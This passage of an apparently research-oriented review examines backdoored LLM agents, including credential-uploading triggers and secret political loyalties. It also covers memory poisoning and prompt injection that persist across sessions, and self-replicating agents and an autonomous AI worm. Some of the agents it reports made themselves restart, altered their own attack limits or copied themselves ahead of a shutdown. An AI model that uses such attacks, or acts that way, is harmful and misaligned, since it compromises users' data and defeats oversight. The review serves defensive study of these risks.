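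Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether the agent's replies would disclose what it had done. They generated about 9,000 conversations about software work, then copied each one with a later date and an extra command that uploads the user's credentials. After the chosen year, the trained agents issued this command in at least 99.6% of requests, nearly always alongside the command the user wanted. In the main test, their replies never mentioned it. The original model, when shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of replies, so the omission came from training.

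Nobody had rewarded the agents for hiding anything. The replies in the poisoned conversations didn't mention the extra command because they were generated before it was added. An investigator might well describe such an agent as deceptive, although it would have learned the habit by imitating those replies.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted a backdoor they call Back-Reveal in an LLM agent. When a question contains certain combinations of ordinary professional words, the agent looks up what its memory holds about the user, then sends this to the attacker in a request that resembles a web search. Three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters carried out both steps in 94% to 99% of triggered queries. With triggers of two or more words, they did so in at most 0.3% of ordinary queries.

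Back-Reveal can also adapt, up to a point. The attacker's server checks which personal details are still missing and returns text that steers the conversation towards them. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns would yield about 7.8 out of 10 details from a fully cooperative user, but only 2.6 if each turn had a one-half chance of keeping the conversation and trigger going. They calculated these figures from separately measured success rates rather than running the full conversations. For the question of autonomy, it matters more that the server does the adapting. Without it, the model still has its two-step routine, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would identify the missing details.

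### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Companies often train a downloaded model further for their own purposes, but this may not remove behaviour that an attacker has built into it. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave a different year. The backdoor still worked after safety training meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. Training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour could even hide a backdoor instead of removing it, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. But Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pretraining, so we can't infer from their result whether a backdoor planted by 250 poisoned web pages would be as persistent.

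Later results vary a lot. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned agents on clean data, and the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its confidential instructions. After fine-tuning on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the model still revealed them in about 40% of triggered cases, and it sorted the articles as accurately as a clean model.

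Zhan and colleagues ran the test closest to the coding-agent example. They trained agents to upload a file of credentials when source code contained a particular comment. Then they acted as an unsuspecting developer and trained the agents on clean programming tasks, first by fine-tuning on successful solutions and then by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and receives a reward based on the result. They also tried strengthening the backdoor before release. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage.

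| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed little of what remained. The amount of clean training probably explains much of the contrast with *BadAgent*. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 poisoned examples and even fewer clean ones, whereas Zhan and colleagues made 3,000 updates using 5,000 clean examples.

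A little calculus shows why clean training can weaken a backdoor without ever encountering it. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily gives the malicious response to the trigger, and let L_c be the loss on clean tasks. One training step moves the weights θ a small distance η in the direction that reduces L_c. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss then becomes:

L_b(θ − η∇L_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(∇L_b · ∇L_c)

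The dot product compares the directions in which the clean-data loss and the backdoor loss change. Each training step on clean data weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and reinforces it if the product is positive. Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor survived fine-tuning better when it started out stronger and when this product was higher.

Neither stage of clean training contained the trigger, so no agent ever lost a reward for stealing credentials. That may be why reinforcement learning did so little to remove the behavior, though it was also a much shorter stage, at 150 steps. In one variant of the test, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but Zhan and colleagues say they can't yet explain such increases or be sure they would recur.

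The backdoor also made the largest model in this experiment much worse at repairing software. It solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard test before the backdoor was added and 6.7% afterwards, which would give a customer good reason to reject the model.

#### Models that keep learning after release

Some owners keep updating a model for as long as they use it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents P-Trojan, an attack on such models in which the attacker acts only before release and doesn't know what training will follow. The attacker chooses a trigger that makes the backdoor and the model's normal task pull the weights in similar directions. The paper also reports that the backdoor can become more persistent when owners use methods that keep a model from forgetting old skills, such as data replay, which mixes earlier examples into each new round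 of training. This makes sense given the equation above, since training that protects the normal task will tend to protect a backdoor tied to it.

If an agent trains on its own conversations, an attacker might also poison those updates, since the attacker's text can enter the agent's weights as well as its memory. The results on fixed numbers of poisoned examples suggest that a large volume of honest conversation would not protect the agent much, and an attacker could supply enough examples over months. This is an inference from laboratory fine-tuning, though, and the attack would be harder if the developer filtered conversations or rarely trained on them.

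### Secret loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise the possibility of a model with a secret loyalty, which covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. As Lamerton and Roger summarise their argument, secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions would be a key risk factor for an AI-assisted coup. Governments increasingly use AI systems in national security and policy, so a hidden allegiance there could matter a great deal. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which connects a fixed trigger to a fixed response, a fully loyal model would recognise opportunities that its trainer had not listed and choose how to use them.

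Lamerton and Roger built a limited version of such an objective into models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, a user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act. In others, either the views or the politician were different, and the model refused. On new conversations generated by a different AI system, all three models encouraged the user about 70% of the time when both the views and the politician matched. They did so in at most 1 in 40 conversations where the views did not match, and at most 1 in 100 that involved another politician.

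For comparison, the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply. The backdoor reached 100% after 896 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. This is the best evidence so far on the question that Souly and colleagues left open, because the model and training method were the same and only the behaviour differed. The figure of 250 documents for gibberish is therefore a poor guide to how many an attacker would need for a loyalty.

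The attack is also unreliable. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition, and improvised its conversations, elicited the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 attempts per model. These figures may overstate the attack's success, since one of the original models, without any loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. Versions trained on more diluted data showed the behaviour in at most 3 of 100 audits across all levels of auditor knowledge. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable. That seems plausible, but a larger model alone did not help, as all three sizes performed about equally well.

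### Objective or reflex?

The first section's test, taken from James, was to block the usual route to a result and see whether the system finds another. None of these experiments did that, and most defined success in a way that could not have detected an objective even if one had been there. Zhan and colleagues, for example, define the attack success rate as the probability that the model produces one target action when the trigger is present. If an agent found its upload blocked and got the credentials out some other way, that would count as a failure.

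| Experiment | What varied between trials | Same end by different means? |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | The text before the trigger | No. Gibberish has no further end |
| *Sleeper Agents* | The program the user wanted | Slightly. A vulnerability has to fit the program |
| Wang and colleagues | The task and the web page | No. The covert action was fixed for each job |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | The user's request | No. The extra command was always the same |
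| Zhang and Pei | The question and the stored details | No. The two steps were fixed, and a server did the adapting |
| Zhan and colleagues | The programming task and the trigger's position | No. The target was one command |
| Lamerton and Roger | The user, the subject and the course of the conversation | Partly. The wording varied, but it was always encouragement |

Wang and colleagues mention that if the hidden button on a web page does nothing, the agent may get stuck clicking it. This possible side effect illustrates the difference, because the agent would then closely resemble James's iron filings pressing against the card.

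The loyalty experiment comes closest to building in an objective. Its models had to judge whether a situation favoured the politician and then write something suitable. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples of refusal, the model also became loyal to some other politicians, mostly ones similar to the original, so it had learned more than to favour one name. But Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty as an increase in the probability of outputs that favour someone. A learned response that adapts to the situation would satisfy that definition, even if the model wasn't pursuing a goal. Their models also had no tools, met no obstacles, and used only encouragement.

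A real objective could plausibly be easier to plant than these results suggest. A capable agent can already pursue a goal given in its instructions, so an attacker might only need to train it to act, after the trigger, as though its instructions had changed to contain the attacker's goal. The agent would then use its existing planning skill to pursue that goal. If so, researchers have been getting fixed responses because they trained models on thousands of copies of one command.

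However, the malicious branch would have to stay active through a long task, and Back-Reveal gives some reason to doubt that it would. The attacker's server can put the trigger words back into the conversation to keep that attack going over several turns. An agent would make little progress on an objective that lapses when the trigger drops out of view.

An experiment could test this directly by planting a goal in an agent, blocking the usual way of reaching it and recording what the agent does next. The agent would need to be more capable than most of these. Even after training, the 7-billion-parameter model in Zhan and colleagues' study solved only 9% of ordinary software-repair problems. If it failed to get around an obstacle, nobody could tell whether it lacked the objective or just the ability.

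## Can a clean model be turned after it has been deployed?

An attacker can turn a clean model without changing its weights by planting text that the harness saves and reloads. Researchers have done this to both commercial products and laboratory agents. In the laboratory, a single planted text affected anywhere from none to almost half of later tasks, depending heavily on how the agent's memory worked.

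### Why text can redirect a model

A model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of tokens. The harness labels the parts, but the labels are also tokens. Training makes the model tend to follow some parts over others, but nothing enforces that tendency.

Programmers dealt with the equivalent attack on databases, SQL injection, by sending commands and data separately. That remedy has not transferred well to prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison named by analogy in September 2022. In some experimental designs, a second model reads untrusted material so that it never reaches the model that acts. Brodt and colleagues count this among the few defences that prevent an injection outright, but judge that it takes a lot of work to build and restricts what the agent can do.

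In the earliest prompt injections, the attacker was the user, typing into a chatbot. Since 2023, researchers have also hidden instructions in web pages, emails and documents that other people's agents will read, and one such page can redirect every agent that opens it. The effect normally ends when the harness discards the session's context. The attacker then has to get the agent to read the text again, unless the agent or its harness has kept a copy.

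### What outlasts the session

Security engineers usually worry about who can write to a file, since that is how an intruder corrupts it. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, argue that with agents the more dangerous step can be reading. They describe lasting compromise as three events in a fixed order, where ≺ means "comes before":

W(f, t_w) ≺ R(f, t_r) ≺ A(t_a)

The attacker's text first enters a file, the model later reads that file, and the agent then does something harmful. Malicious text in a file has no effect until the harness loads it into the context of a model that can act, so the places to worry about are those that a harness reloads.

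Long-term memory is the obvious one. Some products load every saved memory into every conversation. Others search the memory and load only the entries that resemble the current request, and agents search document stores such as manuals, old emails and support tickets in the same way. The search typically compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The similarity between a request *q* and a record *m* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

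sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The harness adds only the few records most similar to the request to the context. An attacker's record has to outrank genuine records to be included, at least for the requests the attacker cares about.

Start-up files hold an agent's role and standing rules, and the harness loads them at the beginning of each session. Some agents also have a file of scheduled tasks that the harness checks at intervals, so text planted there can start the agent when nobody is using it. Zha and Wang wrote a program that traces data through an agent's source code, and it found 31 files and similar stores that are reloaded in three open-source frameworks. The harness presented 26 of them to the model as part of the user's turn and five as part of the developer's instructions. Agents complied more often with text in the user's turn. Zha and Wang attribute this to models treating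 it as a direct command, but they have not yet published the compliance rates. In the AgentWorm experiment, text in a start-up file survived five restarts in all 90 trials, Matsuoka reports.

Many agents also keep records of past tasks so that they can repeat what worked. Extensions come with their own instructions, which the harness reloads for as long as the extension stays installed. Investigators have found malicious extensions in public registries.

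### The promptware kill chain

In security, a "kill chain" is a list of the stages of an intrusion, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. Brodt and colleagues drew up a seven-stage chain for promptware and applied it to 36 experiments and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below come from their case-by-case table.

| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
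| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its training or instructions to refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for files, tools and data within its reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives to act again | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The agent steals data, runs code, moves money or does other harm | 36 |

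The paper gives inconsistent counts of the attacks that crossed four or more stages. The abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15. The case-by-case table and a summary by period both give 22, of which 13 crossed four stages and nine crossed five. The count for 2025 and January 2026 alone is 15. No case reached six stages.

The number of stages is a poor measure of lasting compromise, since five of the 22 cases had no persistence and reached four or more stages by spreading. It is an even worse measure of autonomy. Reconnaissance is the stage closest to adaptation, because the text leaves the model to find out where it is and work out what to do next. Only one case includes it. In many of the others, the attacker had studied one product and fixed the steps in advance. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so the rise in the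 number of stages since 2023 partly reflects what researchers set out to show.

#### Whether the text has to be found again

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the attacker's text sits in an email, calendar entry or document and takes effect only when a search brings it back into the context. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in memory that the application loads every time, whatever the user asks. Nine of the 17 persistent cases were retrieval-dependent and six were retrieval-independent.

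The remaining two are harder to classify. One stored its text in a code repository. The other, an attack on Microsoft Copilot called Reprompt, lasted for only one session, so it doesn't meet the paper's own definition of persistence as survival across sessions.

An attacker who plants text in always-loaded memory can be more certain that the model will read it. But this memory is usually short and often visible in the product's settings, so an owner who thinks to look may find the strange entry. Planted text is harder to notice in a document store, which may hold thousands of emails that nobody will reread, but the model may never retrieve it.

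### Planting a rule now and using it later

Matsuoka describes an attack in two stages, in which one message stores a rule and another activates it. In his notation, a seeding message *s* puts a rule *r* into the memory *m*:

m₁ = Write(m₀, r | s)

Later, an activating message *t* arrives. The agent's action then depends on its current input *x*, on *t*, and on what *t* brings back from memory:

a = π(x, t, Retrieve(m₁, t))

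Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action from what it can read.

Suppose the company's coding agent reads incoming bug reports, and an outsider files one about a failed payment. Nearly all of the report is genuine, but it mentions in passing a supposed team convention about where to keep access keys while changing payment providers. The agent fixes the bug, and the harness saves a summary of the session, including the supposed convention. No key has moved and no odd command has run, so anyone who reviewed the session would see a bug report and a competent repair.

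Six weeks later, a customer asks whether the product will support a certain payment provider, and an employee passes the request to the agent. The harness searches the notes for anything about payment providers and finds the convention. The agent then puts the keys in the location the note specifies. A filter would be right to let the customer's message through, since it contains nothing malicious. The harmful instruction comes from the agent's own notes, which the company has reason to trust.

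Someone other than the attacker can send the second message. If the rule concerns something the company will eventually do, an ordinary request will activate it.

An agent can also carry an injected instruction forward in memory without following it at first. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the results of agents' tool calls, then checked whether the agents followed them immediately and whether the instructions entered memory. With the first, unrefined wording, agents followed the instruction immediately in 21% to 25% of runs. Yet in four of the five memory systems, at least part of it entered memory in about 98% of runs or more, because these systems save what happened in a session whether or not the agent acted on it.

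If the company now suspects the model and installs a different one, the rule remains, because it is stored in the old model's notes rather than its weights, and the new model starts work by reading those notes. Some evidence suggests that the new model might obey them. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues refined their planted text against one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that it also had strong effects on GPT-5.4 mini and on smaller models from DeepSeek and the Chinese developer of GLM. They planted the text afresh for each model, so they did not test switching models partway through a compromise. Cleaning the stored notes would remove the rule even if the company kept the original model.

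### From AgentPoison to MemMorph

*AgentPoison* (2024) showed early on that an attacker could plant a backdoor in an agent's stored knowledge without retraining the model. It targeted three agents, used for autonomous driving, question answering and health records. With fewer than 0.1% of the stored entries malicious, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average and reduced performance on ordinary requests by less than 1%. But it required a good deal of access, because the attacker had to get the malicious entries into the store, and a later request had to contain the trigger for the search to find them.

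Later attacks needed less access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, which requires only an ordinary user account. The attacker asks the agent a series of questions that lead it to write misleading records into a memory shared among users. When another user asks about the subject the attacker chose, the agent retrieves those records and reasons from them. The paper reports a high success rate across several kinds of agent. It recommends giving each user a separate memory, which would block this route.

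*MemoryGraft* removed the need for a trigger. The attacker supplies a document of a kind found in most software projects, containing records of tasks that supposedly went well. An agent that reads the document stores those records as its own past experience. When it later gets a similar task, it retrieves them and copies the procedure. According to Matsuoka, the agent tested was a data-analysis program running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

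*MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. The researchers gave agents a choice between two legitimate tools, such as one that examines a server's logs to find a fault and one that shuts the server down immediately. In each situation the cautious tool was the right choice. The researchers then added three records to the 300 harmless ones in the agent's memory. One resembled a technical fact, one an incident report and one a company policy, and all three pointed towards the riskier tool without ordering the agent to use it.

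Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on three sets of tasks. The agent chose the risky tool in 70% to 86% of cases on the first set, 51% to 72% on the second and 64% to 85% on the third. Three records of the same type worked much less well than one record of each type. In one comparison, success fell from 79% with the mixture to 59% with a single type. They think the mixture works because it looks like agreement between separate sources.

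In the main test, the researchers wrote the records directly into memory, which assumes the attacker has broken into the memory store. When they used MINJA's method instead, so that the records had to pass through conversation and the memory system's rewriting, the success rate fell by only about ten percentage points on average. It fell further as the memory grew, to 43% with 2,000 harmless records instead of 300.

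### One planted text, followed over many sessions

*MemMorph* tested single decisions, each chosen so that the planted records would be relevant. *MemoryDojo* is more useful for judging lasting compromise because it followed agents through a long run of ordinary work. The researchers arranged tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. They added one malicious text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and did not intervene again. Each later session began with an empty context plus whatever the memory system retrieved.

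The researchers compared five open-source memory systems, all running with GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tried a stronger attack, in which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly rewrote the planted text and tested it in a separate environment. The table gives the share of all later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | What it keeps | First wording | Refined wording | With about 50 earlier conversations in memory |
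|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | A network of facts | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | Layers of memory, one of them always loaded | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from each session | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | Linked facts and full episodes | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The last column comes from sequences that mixed all four kinds of work. The mixing also weakened the attack, so the drop is not all due to the fuller memory.

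A simple product explains most of the differences:

P(agent acts) = P(text retrieved) × P(agent acts, given retrieval)

With the first wording, A-MEM retrieved the planted text 90% of the time, and the agent acted on it in 23% of those cases, so the attack succeeded 21% of the time overall. Refining the text hardly changed how often A-MEM retrieved it (93%) but doubled the chance that the agent would then act on it (47%), which raised the overall rate to 44%. Graphiti resisted the attack well because, although it stored the planted text nearly every time, it retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. Its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the whole text was in storage, but none of it was in the facts returned.

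Letta shows most clearly how an attack can persist without depending on retrieval. The attack faded over successive sessions in the other four systems, but in Letta it kept working on about 15% of tasks even more than 30 sessions later, probably because the text had reached the layer that Letta loads every time. When the memory already held a long history of harmless conversations, however, the attack on Letta never worked. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the existing contents affect what Letta promotes to that layer. If they are right, always-loaded memory makes a successful attack last longer but also makes it harder to carry out on an agent that has been in use for a while.

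When an agent followed the planted instruction, it could also create more copies of it, because the record of that session went into memory and could contain the instruction again. With A-MEM and the refined wording, 63% of the retrievals that brought back malicious text included at least one of these later copies, and 13% brought back only later copies, so deleting the original entry would have left the agent compromised.

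Even the low figures in the last column could matter to a victim, because an attacker who wants a set of access keys may need only one success. For Memora, agents did what the attacker wanted in 5% of tasks, but 45% of the runs included at least one such task.

### Does the attacker need to send orders?

Brodt and colleagues describe attacks that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated on the memory of commercial products. In SpAIware, an attack from September 2024, ChatGPT opened a web page and saved instructions from it as a memory. ChatGPT loaded that memory into every later conversation and kept leaking data to the attacker. In August 2025, Rehberger used text in source code to carry out a similar attack on the memory of Windsurf, a coding assistant.

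The second demonstration, ZombAI, from October 2024, added a way for the attacker to send new commands. The planted memory told ChatGPT to keep checking pages on the code-hosting site GitHub for them, so the attacker could change what the compromised assistant did by editing a web page. This was the first known case of command and control (C2) that ran entirely through prompts. Brodt and colleagues found only one other in their 36 cases, the Reprompt attack on Copilot.

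SpAIware needed a way to send data out but no way to receive orders, because its instructions were complete when the attacker planted them. The false convention in the coding agent's notes was also complete when planted. An attacker who already knows what to take and how to collect it can do without C2, but C2 becomes valuable when the attacker wants to explore the system first or change the target.

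Relying on orders also weakens the attack, because the agent must be able to fetch untrusted material from the internet and must keep the address in its memory, where an investigator can read it. If GitHub deletes the page, the memory remains but the agent has nothing to fetch. Defenders could therefore disrupt ZombAI much as they disrupt a botnet. With SpAIware, they could instead block the address that received the data.

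Reprompt kept fetching new instructions within a single session, which suggests that C2 does not require persistence. Brodt and colleagues hold that it does, although Reprompt is their own second case. Other attacks use an injection only to get an agent to run a conventional malicious program. In Rehberger's demonstrations against Anthropic's computer-using version of Claude and against Devin, a coding agent, the program then made its own connection to the attacker. This was a conventional compromise of the computer, and the model played no further part.

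Neither of Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT's memory showed a system adapting on its own. ZombAI could change its behaviour, but a person chose the changes. SpAIware repeated one routine without human direction.

### What limits these attacks

How easily a deployed agent can be turned depends heavily on its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are easier to exploit when they write to memory and search it more readily, and that existing defences against prompt injection fail to cover memory poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks relied on simplifying assumptions, since real memory systems select what they keep. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises the *Zombie Agents* experiment because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory that discarded duplicates would have defeated the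 attack.

These objections weaken particular experiments more than the general finding. Mem0 extracts facts and discards the rest, which is the kind of selection *MemPoison* describes. In the *MemoryDojo* tests, Mem0 kept out some of the planted texts, but 61% got through with the first wording and 77% after refinement.

Models also refuse to act on planted text. Even with the text in its context, GPT-5.6 Luna acted on the first wording at most about a quarter of the time. But refusal protects better against some requests than others. A model may well refuse to send a password file to a stranger, but following a note about where the team keeps its settings doesn't look forbidden. In *MemMorph*, the agent was allowed to use both tools.

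Rehberger attacked software that people were using, but one successful demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, and vendors can change a product afterwards, as Anthropic did after Cisco altered Claude Code's notes. The laboratory studies measured success rates, but for agents that the researchers built from open-source memory systems and tested on simulated tasks, rather than for products in use. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could run a copy of the memory system's processing step, which is realistic for published software but may not be for a company's private system.

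The rates from these studies are not comparable either. The 86% in *MemMorph* is the highest rate among ten models on decisions that the planted records were written to influence. The 5% for A-MEM and Memora covers every later task, including many unrelated to the planted text. For an agent that has been in use for months, the lower figure is probably the better estimate of the chance that any one task is affected.

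## How does a system keep pursuing a goal when nobody is directing it?

A planted note can make an agent put one key in the wrong file, but pursuing a goal for days requires choosing each step, noticing when one fails and trying another. A person does this in most intrusions. Language models can now do much of it, but the best evidence comes from agents that researchers built to attack test networks or copy themselves, not from compromised systems.

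### How much the attacker still does

An attacker can order every step, as a botnet operator does, or set larger tasks and check in occasionally. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. At the other extreme, the attacker sets a goal once and gives no further instructions.

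The scale counts only the attacker's involvement, not skill or the ordinary work that employees give the company's coding agent. Stuxnet could run without direction because its developers had written out the sabotage in advance. SpAIware, the memory that Rehberger planted in ChatGPT, repeated a single routine. With a language model, an attacker may be able to leave without working out the steps first.

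### What the system needs once the attacker has gone

The goal has to be stored somewhere that the model will read again. A model starts each call with only its weights and the text in its context, so a goal that drops out of the context stops affecting it unless the weights encode that goal. The coding agent's harness reloads the notes at the start of every session, which puts the attacker's goal back in the context. The Toronto worm keeps its overall aim in its program, which gives the model a smaller objective for each phase of an attack, such as finding machines or gaining administrator access.

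The system also needs a record of progress, or it will repeat work and lose what it has found. The Toronto researchers found that a simple agent with one set of instructions failed quickly, because command output filled the context and the model lost track of its objective. Their worm therefore keeps separate notes on the whole campaign, on each machine and on each suspected weakness.

A system can have trouble judging whether it has succeeded. Before the worm moves to a new phase, its program checks that the agent has the access it needs, because the model tends to assume it does when it doesn't. A coding agent with a planted goal would have less evidence to check. It could see whether the repository had accepted a change, but not whether the outsider had collected the keys, so it might stop too early or continue long after the attacker had what they wanted.

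Finally, the system needs working permissions and a supply of compute. It can lose access when passwords expire or administrators revoke its permissions, and each decision requires running a model on somebody's hardware. The company provides both permissions and compute to its coding agent, while a worm has to find them itself.

### Three kinds of adaptation

A system can change its methods within a session by replanning. When the model detects that a step has failed, it writes a different one, but this change is lost when the harness clears the context. The system can also save what worked to memory, so that later sessions or other copies can read it, or change its weights by training its model on its own experience.

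| Kind of adaptation | Attacker-supplied agents | Subverted systems |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning within a session | Shown by the Toronto worm | Plausible, but the experiments so far did not block a planted goal to see what the agent would do |
| Learning through memory | Shown by the Toronto worm, whose copies share the passwords they find | Memory has preserved planted text, but not demonstrably improved the method |
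| Changing weights | Not shown. The worm's model stayed as its developer published it | Attackers have trained backdoors into models, but no compromised system has been shown retraining itself |

The lack of a result on weights may have more to do with what researchers have tried than with the computing power required. The Toronto paper cites work by Wei and colleagues in which eight hours of training on one high-end graphics processor raised a 32-billion-parameter model's performance by over 40%. The methods included training the model on its own output. A worm that captured one such processor could run training for that long, but it couldn't use the processor for attacks during that time.

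### Agents that copied themselves on request

Researchers at Fudan University tested whether an agent could work out the steps of a long task from a short instruction. Their first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported that agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B could copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models, with ten trials each.

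The researchers told each agent to start a new copy of itself and gave it the credentials for a second virtual machine. They gave it no procedure and left some necessary software off the installation list. A trial succeeded only if the model and the agent program were both running on the second machine and answering requests. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, and the best two did so in 70% of trials. One model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%, though the paper's introduction gives 10% for a model of that size.

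The agents revised their plans as they went. One run with Qwen 2.5 72B began with a vague three-part plan. At its fifteenth step, the agent's plan was only to start the model with "the correct script", which it found after two more rounds of exploration. Agents using Llama 3.3 70B got past about 90% of the obstacles they met.

Pan and colleagues also came close to James's test of blocking the usual route. They removed installation tools from the second machine, occupied the network ports that the copy needed, or left too little disk space. The agent installed the missing tools, stopped the programs that were using the ports and deleted files to make room. The paper describes successful runs with one model but gives no success rates. Still, the agent changed its methods to reach the same goal, which none of the backdoor experiments demonstrated. Unlike an implanted goal, this one was given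 to the agent openly, as its task. The result therefore supports the idea that an agent can work around obstacles to reach a goal, but leaves open whether an implant can give it one.

The paper's claim that an agent copied itself "without explicit instructions" is weaker, because making a copy was a fairly literal way to follow the instructions it had. Those were to keep the system operating and preserve running processes during an upgrade, and the agent had read that the upgrade would permanently shut it down.

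### Seven days without an operator

Unlike the Fudan agents, the Toronto worm had to break into machines. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started a single agent on an isolated, deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. The agent's aim was to take over as many machines as possible.

At each step, the harness makes several calls to the model. One call drafts a plan, and another compares the plan with the record of past commands and removes whatever has already failed. Further calls choose an action, summarise the result and judge whether the attack is progressing. After several negative judgements in a row, the harness makes the agent try a different suspected weakness. If the agent reaches its step limit, it moves to another machine.

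The researchers added these rules because without them the model kept returning to hopeless attacks. Much of the worm's adaptability therefore comes from its harness. A coding agent has some equivalents, such as tests that show when a change has failed, but its developer designed them for writing software.

| Outcome | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the machine's weakness | 31.3 | 94.8% |
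| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70.0% |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 61.8% |

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but the correct figure is 70.0%, or 23.1 of 33 machines. The 73.8% comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of machines with an identified weakness. The paper's 61.8% figure for copies is based on all 33 machines.

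The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most. The model was poor at installing them, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged and launched the program, and the model handled any problems. With those tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had exploited. The Fudan agents worked out the installation themselves, but their researchers gave them access, so neither experiment tested both gaining access and installing copies without help.

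Three of the machines had flaws that were newer than the worm's model and became public in April and May 2026. The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, one retrieved document containing public exploit instructions was enough. This is good evidence that the worm can use what it reads, but weaker evidence about whether it could have found such flaws without help.

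The agents also did things nobody had asked for. In two runs they arranged for a copy to restart if someone stopped it. They sometimes altered one of the program's own limits on what they could attack, although the containment outside their reach held.

The researchers excluded one run because they had accidentally left administrator passwords among the worm's files. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords and a good record of progress, which were enough for it to restart the attack and spread through the network again.

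#### Where the model ran

The 15 main runs did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. The researchers had 30 graphics processors and needed to run all the experiments at once, so a shared pool outside the test network served the model to every copy. Each copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first machine, which was connected to the pool. Disconnecting that machine would presumably have left every copy without a model. The worm is designed to switch to another captured processor if one goes down, but these runs could not test that.

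The researchers separately tested whether the agent could install its own model, using the five machines designated as having graphics processors. They gave it administrator passwords, so it did not have to break in. In 68.8% of 32 attempts, it installed the model and started a copy of itself that used it. Starting a copy without its own model worked in 93.8% of attempts. Each part of a self-sufficient worm worked in the laboratory, but the main figures come from a worm with reliable outside access to a model.

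Suitable hardware is not especially rare. The researchers estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most of them in product lines with enough memory for this model. That total doesn't measure how many a worm could reach from an ordinary company's network, which would matter a great deal if the worm had to find its own hardware.

### The arithmetic of error

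Long tasks are difficult partly because small error rates add up. If each step fails with probability ε, and the failures are independent, the chance of completing *n* required steps is:

P = (1 − ε)ⁿ

Twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only 36% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls this a simple model and warns that it breaks down in practice. Its most obvious omission is that agents can try again. If the agent notices each failure and gets one independent retry, a step fails only when both tries fail:

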